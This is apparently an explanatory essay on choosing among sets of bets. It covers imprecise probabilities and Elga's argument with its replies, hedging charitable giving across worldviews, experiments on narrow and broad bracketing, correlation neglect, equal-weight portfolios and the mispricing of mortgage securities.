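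Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. As Bradley later summarised their view, a theory should never oblige anyone to take a sure loss, but it need not forbid every set of choices that leads to one. Maximality meets this requirement because it never obliges anyone to refuse both bets. But the requirement is weak, since someone asking for advice about Elga's bets would want to be told not to turn down a guaranteed $5.

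Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, gives that advice without reducing the range to one number. If you accept A, you will end up with A alone or with both bets, which are both reasonable plans. If you refuse A, you may end up with B alone, which is reasonable, or with nothing, which is not. You cannot count on yourself to accept B later, because by Elga's own argument about Sally, refusing A will give you no reason to. So you should accept A now. Sud's rule forbids an action if reasonable later choices could turn it into an unreasonable plan and some other action does not carry that risk.

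The rule never refers to past choices, so Sally gets the same answer in both situations. Sud proves that it works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single event. The rule has some odd consequences. If the bookmaker offers B first, you must accept B instead of A. If your twin will decide about B but you will receive the winnings, you may refuse A, even though the same money is at stake. Sud answers that it does seem to matter to rationality whether one person makes both decisions.

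The rule does not help with some longer menus. In Sud's game show, a contestant who has no idea whether some claim q is true opens one of doors 1 to 3 and then one of doors 4 to 6. The table gives the total winnings in dollars, first if q is true and then if it is false.

| | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 first | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 first | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
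| Door 3 first | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

At the second stage, the contestant can reasonably choose door 4, 5 or 6. But whether q is true or false, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, and so do doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 also pay less than doors 1 and 6 in either case. Every first choice can therefore lead to a pair that is certain to pay less than another pair. Sud concludes that Elga's argument still works in this more elaborate form.

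Mahtani doubts that people with unclear probabilities can predict their own bets. If you glimpse a jar of sweets and someone asks whether it holds at least 150, you may answer on a whim. You may also decide on a whim whether to bet on a claim whose probability you can put only somewhere between 10% and 80%. If the bookmaker's slips blew away and you had to decide again five minutes later, you might well decide differently. You therefore cannot fill in the worst-case table, because you do not know what you will do about B.

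Mahtani thinks a satisfactory rule must allow people to waver over such bets and still explain why refusing both is foolish. PLAN and SEQUENCE could do both, if someone can answer Elga's objections to them. Elga's own position also has a problem, because sensible people waver over such bets all the time. If only sharp and stable betting is rational, nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense. Mahtani's objection applies to people who rely on predicting their later choice. It doesn't count against Sud's advice, since a person who can't say whether they will take B has even more reason to take A.

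Bradley objects that Sud's rule forbids too much. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw a marble, put it back, and draw again, winning $1 for each correct bet. On the first draw you must bet on red or on blue, and on the second you must bet on "not blue" or on "not red". Many people prefer known odds, so they choose red and then "not red", which wins $1 in total on average. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice.

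Let b be the chance of blue. Red followed by "not blue" wins 4/3 − b on average, and blue followed by "not red" wins 2/3 + b. One of these beats the cautious pair's average of $1 unless b is exactly 1/3, and a slightly larger prize for blue removes that tie. The cautious pair is then not the best plan under any probability in the set, so Sud's rule excludes it, as do related proposals by Moss and by Susanna Rinard. Bradley counts this against all three, because the wish for known odds is one of the main reasons for using unsharp probabilities.

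### The 2026 debate

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grilo (2026) shared a summary of Elga's paper and endorsed its conclusion. Some people argue that, because probabilities can be unsharp, an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer any action to any other. Grilo took Elga's result as an answer to them.

Michael St. Jules replied with an argument close to Sud's. Accepting A rules out refusing both bets, while refusing A leaves some chance of it unless you can guarantee that you will accept B. Accepting A therefore turns out better in some cases, and you can set the rest aside because neither choice is clearly better in them. The argument requires only that you reason backwards from the last decision, as people with sharp probabilities also do, and not that you commit to a plan.

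Grilo answered with objections drafted by the AI model Claude. One was that St. Jules's comparison works only if you would accept B after accepting A but refuse B after refusing A. If you would accept B in either case, you are choosing between both bets and B alone. If you would refuse B in either case, you are choosing between A alone and nothing. Which is better then depends on the chance of rain, so accepting A is not better on every assumption about what you will do later. Accepting A is still a sensible way to choose between options you can't otherwise rank, because it rules out refusing both bets, the only result that is certainly worse than another.

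Another commenter imagined a match between two unknown teams, with odds of 2:1 on offer for either side. He would decline a bet on one team but take both bets if he knew that both were coming. Someone who turned down each bet as it arrived, without knowing that both were coming, would have made no mistake. Sud takes the same view. Looking ahead lets people combine only the bets they can foresee.

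### The package principle

Elga's bets are the reverse of a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and $60 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't, spending $120 to collect $100. The usual argument is that their probabilities are therefore irrational. This argument relies on the package principle, which lets the values of separate bets be added, to get from "each ticket is acceptable" to "the pair is acceptable".

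Elga's argument against permissive rules moves from "you may refuse each bet" to "you may refuse both". As Sud points out, permission to do each of two things does not generally amount to permission to do both. A dinner guest may be free to take the last slice of cake or the last slice of pie, but not both. Elga needs the claim about Sally to justify that step.

For a chooser with sharp probabilities who values money linearly, the package principle follows from the fact that expected values add. For a worst-case chooser, only half of it survives. If L(X) is the lowest expected value of X across the set, then

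L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y)

The worst case for the total has to come from a single member of the set, while the worst cases for X and Y separately can come from different members. So two bets that are acceptable alone are also acceptable together, and nobody can build a sure loss out of bets that a worst-case chooser would take one by one. Two bets that are unacceptable alone may still be acceptable together, as with Elga's bets, where L(A) + L(B) is −12.5 and L(A + B) is +5.

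Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, defines a betting quotient as the stake divided by the total winnings. Someone who knows that an urn holds 30 red and 70 yellow marbles should accept quotients up to 0.7 on yellow and 0.3 on red, which add up to 1. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80%, and judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning, accepts quotients up to 0.1 on rain and 0.2 on no rain, which add up to only 0.3. They will never pay more for the two bets together than the bets return, but they will also turn down many pairs that cost less than the return.

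According to Sud, the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has argued that this difference blocks Elga's conclusion about belief. The person who pays $60 for each ticket has committed to two conflicting prices, whereas someone undecided about A and B hasn't committed to any. The undecided person may therefore waste $5 by refusing both bets, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with their beliefs.

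### Hedging across worldviews

Before the debate about Elga, St. Jules applied the idea of combining doubtful bets to charity in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*. Saving lives in poor countries helps people, but on some worldviews (combinations of factual and moral beliefs) it does more harm than good, because the people saved will eat farmed animals and affect wild ones in ways that are hard to judge. Campaigns for farmed animals may also harm wild animals. St. Jules suggests looking for a mix of interventions that has a better expected effect than doing nothing on every worldview the giver finds plausible, even if no single intervention does.

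In his illustration, one unit of money goes to poverty, four to farmed animals and five to wild animals. The made-up figures below show how such a mix can work. Each entry is the worst expected effect on a group across the plausible worldviews.

| Spending | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on poverty | +100 | −300 | −50 | −250 |
| 1 unit on farmed animals | 0 | +90 | −100 | −10 |
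| 1 unit on wild animals | 0 | −10 | +100 | +90 |
| The mix of 1, 4 and 5 units | +100 | +10 | +50 | +160 |

Every intervention may harm some group, but the mix helps all three even if everything turns out as badly as the giver thinks plausible.

A commenter named Nicolas objected that if the columns can be added, the mix is unnecessary. Let wᵢ be the money spent on intervention i, and aᵢⱼ its worst-case effect on group j. If the mix does no harm to any group, then summing over the groups gives

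Σᵢ wᵢ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ) ≥ 0

Nobody can spend a negative amount, so at least one of the bracketed sums must be zero or more, and the intervention with that sum is acceptable by itself. In the table it is the work on wild animals, with a sum of +90. A giver who can add the columns could put all ten units there for a worst case of +900 instead of +160. Someone who had no acceptable intervention to begin with would find no acceptable mix either.

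St. Jules agreed that this follows if the effects can be added, and gave two ways in which the argument can fail.

The giver may not know how to weigh one group against another. Suppose one programme does 3 units of good for people and 2 units of harm to animals, while another does 3 units of good for animals and 2 units of harm to people. If a unit for animals is worth k units for people, the programmes are worth 3 − 2k and 3k − 2 respectively. If k could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, either programme could do more harm than good, but together they are worth 1 + k, which is always positive.

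The worst cases may also be mutually exclusive. Suppose programme X is worth t per unit of money and programme Y is worth 1 − t, where t is between −1 and 2. Each programme's value then ranges from −1 to 2. Adding the worst cases gives −2, but the two programmes' values always sum to 1, because any loss in X's value is matched by an equal gain in Y's. This is Elga's pair of bets in another form, and Nicolas's proof does not apply to it.

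St. Jules concedes that such exact cancellation is unrealistic, but it doesn't have to be exact. If Y is worth 1 − t plus another unknown amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the pair is still worth at least 0.5. If that amount could be as low as −2, the pair might do harm.

A limited budget changes what the hedge can achieve. In Elga's story you can take B without giving up A, and taking both is best if the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. But a giver with two units of money who spends one on Y has one less to spend on X.

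| Use of two units | t = −1 | t = 0.5 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two on X | −2 | +1 | +4 |
| Two on Y | +4 | +1 | −2 |
| One on each | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Under any single probability, the mix is worth the average of spending everything on X and spending everything on Y, so it can never be better than both. Anyone willing to put one number on the expected value of t should spend everything on X if it is above 0.5 and everything on Y if it is below. At exactly 0.5, X, Y and the mix are equally good. Under the worst-case rule, a giver with the full range for t must choose the mix. Under maximality, they may choose X, Y or the mix, but may not do nothing. If the giver takes just two worldviews seriously, one with t = −1 and one with t = 2, the mix is best on neither, so E-admissibility rules it out.

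This kind of hedging suits people who cannot settle on a probability and want to avoid harm on every view. St. Jules assumes that each extra unit of money does as much good as the last. If returns diminish, a giver with precise probabilities may also have a reason to divide the money.

The right hedge also depends on what other people fund. Suppose others have already spent ten units on X. With your two units added, the worst-case total is −12 if you choose X, −9 if you split the money and −6 if you spend both units on Y. A giver who applies the worst-case rule to the community's total should put everything into Y, while a giver who considers only their own spending should split it. St. Jules doubts there is any fundamental reason to choose as a community. He also grants that comparing every option with doing nothing fits poorly with consequentialism, which does not usually treat doing nothing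 as special.

One commenter estimated a hedge for donors who want to save people from malaria but worry about farmed animals. On pessimistic assumptions, saving a life adds 60 years of human life, and each of those years keeps ten farmed animals in existence. A dollar given to The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for better treatment of hens, spares hens ten hen-years in battery cages. The commenter guessed that this is a tenth as good as sparing the animals farm life altogether, so each dollar offsets one animal-year. Offsetting 600 animal-years then costs $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving a life, which suggests giving roughly five dollars to malaria charities for every dollar to The Humane League.

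St. Jules liked the approach but doubted the hedge. More hens die on the farm in cage-free systems than in cages, so the campaigns might do harm in the short term. He also thought that the calculation should include the descendants of the people saved and the growth in how much meat they eat, either of which could outweigh everything else in it.

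## How people judge sets of bets

Pooling and hedging help only people who look at the combined outcome of their choices. The executives who refused Thaler's investment may have been protecting their jobs, but most people also ignore the combined outcome in laboratory experiments, where their jobs are not at risk. Psychologists and economists call evaluating bets one at a time narrow bracketing, and evaluating them together broad bracketing.

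### The paired choices

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine that they faced two decisions at once and to examine both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
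| Second | D: a 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 87% |

Most students, 73%, chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. But the amounts add up as follows.

| Pair | Result 25% of the time | Result 75% of the time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +$240 | −$760 | −$510 |
| B and C | +$250 | −$750 | −$500 |

The chances are the same for both pairs, but B and C together leave a person $10 better off in either outcome. Most people turned down B and turned down C when these were separate choices. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined totals to another 86 students, all 86 chose B and C.

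Choosing A and D is an error by any ordinary standard. Both someone who hates risk and someone who loves it should prefer B and C, because that pair has the same odds and leaves them $10 better off whatever happens.

Neither choice in the popular pair looks foolish alone. A has an expected value only $10 below B's, and C and D have the same expected value. Tversky and Kahneman explain the choices with prospect theory, their account of how people decide under risk, in which people value gains and losses rather than final wealth. Each extra dollar matters less as a gain or loss grows, so gaining $240 is worth more than 24% of the value of gaining $1,000, and losing $750 hurts more than 75% as much as losing $1,000. People therefore avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. The 73% who chose A and D is almost exactly 84% of 87%, the share one would expect if students' answers to the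 two questions were unrelated.

### Real money

Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with real payments in pounds, at a hundredth of the original amounts. Participants chose between a sure £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. They knew the draws were independent and that both results would count towards their pay.

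With real money, 28% chose the worse pair, giving up money for nothing. With imaginary money, the share was 34% at the same stakes and about 60% at stakes a hundred times larger, so hypothetical questions may exaggerate the problem. The error persisted when it cost more. In other hypothetical pairs, between 40% and 50% of participants made choices that left them $50 or $75 worse off, whatever their attitude to risk.

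Showing people the combined totals cut the share choosing the worse pair to zero in the laboratory and to 6% in a survey of the US population. In one of the other survey problems, though, 29% chose a worse combination even when shown the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain this, and it suggests that some of the mistakes in such surveys are unrelated to bracketing.

They also estimated that people made about 89% of the survey decisions narrowly. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same utility function. Education had no significant effect on how often people chose a worse pair.

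People who judge each bet separately can end up with a dominated combination of bets, even if their preferences don't follow prospect theory. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that this can happen to anyone who would pay a different amount to avoid a gamble's risk if a fixed sum were added to all its payoffs. Among expected-utility maximisers, that is everyone except those with linear or exponential utility.

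For example, suppose the person with log utility and a wealth of 250 faces two decisions at once and judges each as if it were the only one.

- In the first, they can toss a coin that wins 150 or loses 100, or accept a sure loss of 4.
- In the second, they can toss a coin that wins 350 or 100, or accept a sure gain of 207.

The first toss is as bad for them as a loss of about 5.1, so they accept the loss of 4 instead. The second is as good as a gain of about 208.3, so they toss the coin. They end up gaining either 346 or 96. The opposite choices would have given them 357 or 107, which is 11 more in each case. They give up 29 in expected value to avoid a risk in the first decision, then refuse to give up 18 to avoid an identical risk in the second. Each choice follows from sensible risk aversion, and their only mistake is failing to consider the two together.

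### Separating bracketing from preferences

Choosing A and D shows that someone did not add up the outcomes, but other choices are much less informative. A narrow bracketer who happens to prefer B to A avoids that combination without adding up the outcomes. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, therefore designed tests whose results can either fit narrow bracketing or contradict it.

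In the risk experiment, participants divided tokens between two assets. One asset paid if a die showed 1 to 3 and the other if it showed 4 to 6. Some rounds had one account of tokens and others had two. At the end, the experimenters paid participants the total from all accounts in one randomly chosen round.

In one round, the first account held 10 tokens, each worth $1 in the low-number asset or $1.20 in the high-number asset. The second held 16 tokens, each worth $1 in either asset. Someone who splits both accounts equally receives $13 if the number is low and $14 if it is high. Putting all 10 tokens from the first account into the high-number asset, and splitting the second account into 13 low-number and 3 high-number tokens, pays $13 or $15 instead. A broad bracketer would never hold the low-number asset in the first account and the high-number asset in the second, because switching one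 token in each account to the other asset adds $0.20 to the payoff on a high number and leaves the payoff on a low number unchanged.

A narrow bracketer should divide an account the same way whether it appears alone or beside another. Ellis and Freeman tested this by repeating accounts in different rounds. The test doesn't require knowing how much risk a participant likes, because it compares the participant's own choices with each other.

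In one of two further experiments, participants divided money between two strangers. In the other, they bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a published formula turned the totals into pay, so every round had a right answer. With a small allowance for mistakes, 40–43% of participants in each experiment passed the full test of narrow bracketing, 0–15% passed the test of broad bracketing, and about half passed neither.

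Ellis and Freeman matched each participant with the model that best predicted their choices, penalising models that would fit almost any behaviour. In the 2020 version, 73% of participants overall were closest to narrow bracketing, 14% to broad bracketing and 5% to a mixture of the two, though the results differed between the three experiments. The published version, Ellis and Freeman (2024), gives 74%, 13% and 6%.

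| Experiment | Participants | Narrow | Broad | Mixture | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 99 | 78% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Dividing money between strangers | 102 | 75% | 10% | 4% | 12% |
| Shopping | 101 | 67% | 28% | 4% | 1% |

Many of the 73% whose choices came closest to narrow bracketing failed the strict test of consistency with it, but few people bracketed broadly under either method. Broad bracketing was more common in the shopping experiment, perhaps because people treated it as a problem to solve rather than a matter of taste. They also came closer to the right answer the second time they had two budgets. Ellis and Freeman think narrow bracketing is probably a shortcut rather than a preference, which fits Modibo Camara's argument that bracketing saves computation.

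Another experiment tested bracketing by offering participants trades that together would lose them money. Suppose someone would pay $8 for a mug in a choice that comes with a cash windfall, and $5 in a choice that comes without one. A narrow bracketer who faces both choices at once will buy a mug for $7 in the first and sell one for $6 in the second, ending up $1 poorer with no more mugs than before. When the prices differed because the amounts of money involved differed, 50.3% of participants behaved like narrow bracketers and 14.6% like broad ones. When the prices differed because participants' choices violated expected utility theory, 13.6% were narrow and 46.3% were broad. A person who brackets narrowly in one kind of problem may therefore bracket broadly in another.

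### Gambles that repeat

People treat a series of gambles differently from a single one. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reviews many experiments, including one from 1992 in which Redelmeier and Tversky found that people were more willing to accept a favourable gamble that could lose money if they would play it several times. They were especially willing when the experimenters showed them the chances of each possible total. Redelmeier and Tversky also found that whether people are willing to invest in a risky asset can depend on whether they see it as part of a portfolio or by itself.

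Preferring the series to the single gamble is not an error in itself, because few people meet the condition of Samuelson's theorem over a long series. Changing one's mind because of a chart is harder to defend, since the chart and the words describe the same prospect.

People need the chart partly because they misjudge the odds. Klos, Weber and Weber (2005), in *Investment decisions and time horizon*, asked business graduate students to value simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times, and to estimate the results. The students understood that the standard deviation of the total grows with the number of plays, but they overestimated the chance of losing money overall. For Samuelson's lunch bet, that chance is 50% for one play, about 19% for five and 0.8% for fifty. Their judgments of a gamble's risk depended more on this mistaken estimate than on the standard deviation. The overestimate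 is a mistake under any theory of choice, and it makes a long series look worse than it is.

Webb and Shu (2017), in *Is broad bracketing always better?*, tested whether showing people the possible totals makes them more willing to take every kind of repeated gamble. It should if people are just too timid about single gambles. In one choice, the 144 online participants could take a sure $3 or play a gamble 90 times, with a one in ten chance each time of winning $0.75 and a loss of one cent otherwise. The expected total from the gamble was about $6. Most participants chose the sure $3 over gambles of this kind when they read a verbal description, but most chose the gamble when they saw a chart of the possible totals.

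The effect reversed for losing gambles. In one case, participants chose between a sure loss of $2 and 60 plays of a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $0.25 and a 90% chance of losing $0.10, for an expected loss of about $4. They tended to gamble when they read the description and to take the smaller sure loss when they saw the totals. The same happened with gambles that offered no chance of winning.

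Seeing the total brought people closer to maximising expected value in both directions. In a second experiment, Webb and Shu drew every play separately as a block of coloured dots. They concluded that the totals caused most of the effect, by changing how heavily people weighed losses, and that a reminder of the number of plays did little.

The benefit of seeing gambles together may be fragile. In an earlier experiment by Gneezy and Potters, participants could invest in a gamble with a one-third chance of a profit of 2.5 times their stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake. They invested more when they had to decide for three rounds at once and saw only the combined result. With equal stakes, one win in three rounds is enough for a profit, so the chance of a loss is about 30% over three rounds, compared with 67% in a single round. In *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, Moher and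 Koehler (2010) tested these two changes separately. Students invested more when they saw three identical investments together, but totalling the results for them made no difference.

The effect disappeared when the chance of winning varied between 30% and 37% from one gamble to the next. Moher and Koehler suggest that people can easily expect one win from three identical one-in-three chances, but not from three different gambles. When the chances varied, students who saw three investments at once invested less if they also saw the totals.

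Grouping also had no effect when students chose between a sure $60 and a gamble with a 33% chance of winning $195 and a 67% chance of losing $5. This result is weak evidence about bracketing, because the gamble is worth on average only $1 more than the sure payment. Over the 27 choices in one of the studies, always gambling would beat always taking the $60 only a little more than half the time, so a student who considered the choices together had little reason to switch to gambling.

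DeKay and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that repetition corrects mistakes. Many people prefer a sure $60 to an 80% chance of $100, but also prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 25% chance of $60. Expected utility theory rules out this combination for single gambles, because the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Earlier experiments found that the pattern disappeared when people chose for 5, 10 or 100 plays. In DeKay and colleagues' seven studies, with 2,391 participants, the pattern weakened but did not disappear, even when the experimenters encouraged people to think about the long run.

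Over 100 plays, the first choice is between a certain $6,000 and a gamble that yields about $8,000 on average, with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of yielding less than $6,000. Almost no plausible degree of risk aversion justifies taking the certain $6,000. All but one of the studies used hypothetical payoffs, so some participants may not have thought much about the long run.

### Ignoring how bets are related

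The gambles so far were independent. When payoffs are correlated, people can also make the mistake of neglecting the correlation, which Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, separates from narrow bracketing. In Zhang's model, a narrow bracketer replaces each risk with its certainty equivalent and then combines the two sure amounts. Someone who neglects correlation considers the combined outcome but calculates its probabilities as if the risks were independent. Correlation neglect cannot explain the choices of A and D, because Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment used independent draws.

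The prediction-market tickets show the difference. YES and NO each cost 0.45, and one of them always pays 1. A buyer who thinks the event is 70% likely can see the pair in any of the following ways.

| How the buyer sees the pair | Gain 1.10 | Gain 0.10 | Lose 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| As independent tickets | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| With the worst possible correlation | 30% | 40% | 30% |

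The expected gain is 0.10 in every row, so correlation neglect does no harm to a buyer who cares only about expected money. A risk-averse buyer may turn down a guaranteed profit because they wrongly believe it carries a 21% chance of a loss. Correlation neglect can also make investors underestimate risk and hold too many assets that fall together. Zhang cites experiments on portfolio choice by Eyster and Weizsäcker and by Kallir and Sonsino as evidence that people neglect correlation when they invest.

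Either mistake does the most harm with hedges. In *Too risky to hedge*, Zheng and Zhou (2025) asked participants how much they would pay for lotteries such as a 50% chance of €10. A risk-averse person should pay less than €5 for this lottery alone. In another task, participants already held a risk that paid €10 exactly when the lottery paid nothing. Buying the lottery then guaranteed €10, so a risk-averse person should pay more than €5 for it. Participants who paid the least for the lottery alone should therefore have paid the most for it as a hedge.

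Participants paid less for both. Zheng and Zhou attribute this to narrow bracketing, in which people ignore the risk they already hold. Insurance then looks like one more gamble, and the most cautious people avoid it. This is a clear error because it leaves them with the risk they dislike. Participants also paid less for hedges against a possible loss than for hedges that secured a gain. Zheng and Zhou report that people in another study similarly undervalued high-stakes hedges on the 2015/16 English Premier League football season.

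Zheng and Zhou also estimated how narrowly each participant bracketed. Many were at one extreme or the other, but a substantial share were in between, where Ellis and Freeman found almost nobody. The two methods differ enough to account for some of this gap. Zheng and Zhou fit a detailed model of preferences to each person's prices, and inconsistent answers could look like partial bracketing. Ellis and Freeman penalise the mixed model for its flexibility. Their result supports Zhang's decision to leave that model out. Zhang argues that a shortcut should save effort, and that averaging two evaluations takes more effort than making either one.

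People may also pool only some of their risks. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) models a person who sorts sources of income into groups, judges the risk within each group jointly and then combines the results. Coarser grouping makes choices like A and D easier to avoid.

Prompting people to consider related risks together seems to help. Zheng and Zhou describe a study by Luigi Guiso that offered people an even chance of winning €180 or losing €100. People were less likely to refuse if Guiso had first prompted them to think about the risk to their earnings. Zheng and Zhou also cite a survey in which people were much more likely to choose an annuity, which pays a regular income for life, when the description combined its payments with their other income. But people who consider their risks together can still misjudge how those risks are correlated.

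Someone who knows this about themselves may have good reason to avoid a complicated set of bets. *Correlation Concern* (Ellis, 2021) compares a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares with a portfolio of the same 500 shares in the same proportions. Both pay the same, and trading costs are assumed to be zero, but an investor who worries about misjudging how the shares move together may prefer the fund. The paper models such an investor as considering several possible correlations and judging each portfolio by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility, as in the last row of the ticket table. This caution would be a mistake with the YES and NO tickets, because anyone can check that exactly one of them pays, but few investors could do the equivalent check for 500 shares.

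## Why the joint test is hard to apply

Someone who wants to judge a set of bets together has to know how their payoffs are related, which sets to compare, and which other assets and plans to include. All three are hard to get right, and a person who already wants to make a particular bet can choose answers that favour it.

### Estimating how payoffs move together

Suppose someone splits a sum equally between n bets, each with variance s², and every pair of bets has correlation r. Each pair then has a covariance of rs². Markowitz's formula adds n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each multiplied by 1/n², so the variance of the average result is

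(1/n²) · [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] = s²/n + (1 − 1/n)rs²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of bets grows, but the second approaches rs². With 20 bets and r = 0.2, the variance is 0.05s² + 0.19s² = 0.24s², so the standard deviation is 0.49s, compared with 0.22s if the bets were independent. These 20 bets reduce risk only about as much as four independent ones, and at this correlation no number of bets can reduce it more than five independent ones would.

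Correlations are also hard to estimate. If two bets have a true correlation of 0.2, an estimate from five years of monthly results will fall between −0.06 and 0.43 about 95% of the time. The standard deviation of a bundle of 20 bets would be 0.22s if every pair had a correlation of 0, and nearly 0.7s if every pair had a correlation of 0.43. A new kind of grant or a one-off project may have no past results at all.

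Whether a set of unfavourable bets is worth taking often depends on the correlation between them. The bettor with log utility who could win 150 or lose 100 on each of two coins should accept the pair only if the correlation is below about −0.38. If they estimate −0.5 but the true correlation is −0.2, they will accept a pair they should refuse.

Searching for the best mix makes such errors worse, because the search favours bets that happen to look better in the data than they are. Suppose two shares both have a true expected return of 6% a year above cash, a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The best mix is half of each. Estimates from ten years of data might instead be 8% and 4%, since chance alone produces a gap at least that large about one time in six. On those estimates, the mix with the most return per unit of risk puts 367% of the investor's money in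 the first share, funded partly by short-selling the second (borrowing shares and selling them) to the value of 267%. The investor expects this mix to return 18.7% a year above cash. Its true expected return is still 6%, but its standard deviation is about 34%, compared with 19.5% for the equal mix.

### Equal weights against optimised ones

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models for choosing portfolio weights with the rule of putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets. They used past data to set each model's weights and later data to measure how the portfolios performed. Across seven datasets, no model consistently beat equal weights on return per unit of risk, certainty-equivalent return or the amount of trading required. They concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gains from optimal diversification.

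By one estimate, based on figures typical of US shares, the basic optimising model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. More assets require more data because there are many more quantities to estimate. With 25 assets, an investor has to estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. With 50, there are 1,225 covariances alone.

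Other researchers have since proposed rules that they say beat equal weights. Li compares 13 such rules with 1/N over many datasets, because a rule can look successful if its inventors test it only on datasets that suit it. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) replicates the original study and reaches the conclusion in its title. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a story that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer likes to tell, in which Markowitz divided his own retirement savings equally.

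An investor who weights assets equally still has to decide which assets to include. Choosing one share fund and one bond fund puts half the money in shares, while choosing three share funds and one bond fund puts three quarters there. The rule also assumes that every asset on the list is worth holding. The datasets in the 2009 study included the ten sectors of the S&P 500, which investors can reasonably expect to gain over time. Money split equally among ten lottery tickets would lose at the tickets' average rate. So the evidence favours simple weights for spreading money over good bets, but it doesn't show whether a losing bet is a good enough hedge to keep.

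### Mortgage securities

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks pooled risky loans and bonds and sold claims on each pool, called tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $1. The junior claim pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim pays $1 unless both default. If d is the correlation between the defaults, both bonds default with probability 0.01 + 0.09d.

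| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the junior claim fails | Chance that the senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two claims together pay $1.80 on average in every row, because expected values add. Correlation only moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one, so an investor who buys the senior claim thinking its risk is 1% may be taking a 10% risk.

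Banks could then repeat the process with the junior claims. A senior claim on two junior claims from separate pools fails 3.6% of the time if all four bonds default independently, but 10% of the time if they all default together.

Coval and colleagues simulated this second stage with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, and the default correlation within each pool was 0.2. The middle claim on each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When they pooled the 40 middle claims and divided them up again, the new middle claim earned AAA, the highest rating. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 cut its expected payoff by 25%, and raising the bonds' default risk from 5% to 10% halved it. The senior claims on the original pools lost almost nothing on average in either case.

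Many real securities went through two such stages, starting from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so there were few records of how these loans defaulted. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes Gary Witt, a former managing director at the rating agency Moody's, who said that the firm had no good model of the correlations between mortgage securities and so "made them up" by asking its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. In *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010), he said that the model Moody's was using when he joined in 2000 assumed that defaults were independent.

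Moody's revised its correlation estimates in 2005, but it used data from years when house prices were rising and few borrowers fell behind. It concluded that mortgage securities were less correlated with each other than securities backed by credit card debt or car loans. When house prices fell across the country, mortgage securities failed at roughly the same time, and Moody's adopted correlations two to three times as high.

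Data from good years can contain no sign of a shared cause of failure. Suppose two bonds each default 5% of the time in normal years and 55% of the time in a housing slump, and that one year in ten is a slump. Each bond's overall default risk is then 10%. If the defaults are independent within each type of year, someone who has seen only normal years would expect both bonds to default 0.25% of the time. The true figure is 3.25%, thirteen times as high. Anyone relying on a set of bets should therefore ask which single event could make them all fail, even if they have never failed together before.

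Coval and colleagues point out that, besides the misjudged correlations, more borrowers defaulted than expected and lenders recovered less from them. The rating agencies also had a reason to assume low correlations, because this allowed banks to sell larger AAA tranches and the banks chose which agencies to pay. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, accept that some banks probably shopped around for good ratings, but note that two or three agencies rated more than 80% of the tranches, which left less room for shopping around. They put more blame on statistical models that ignored the risk of defaults rising throughout the economy.

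### Searching for the best set

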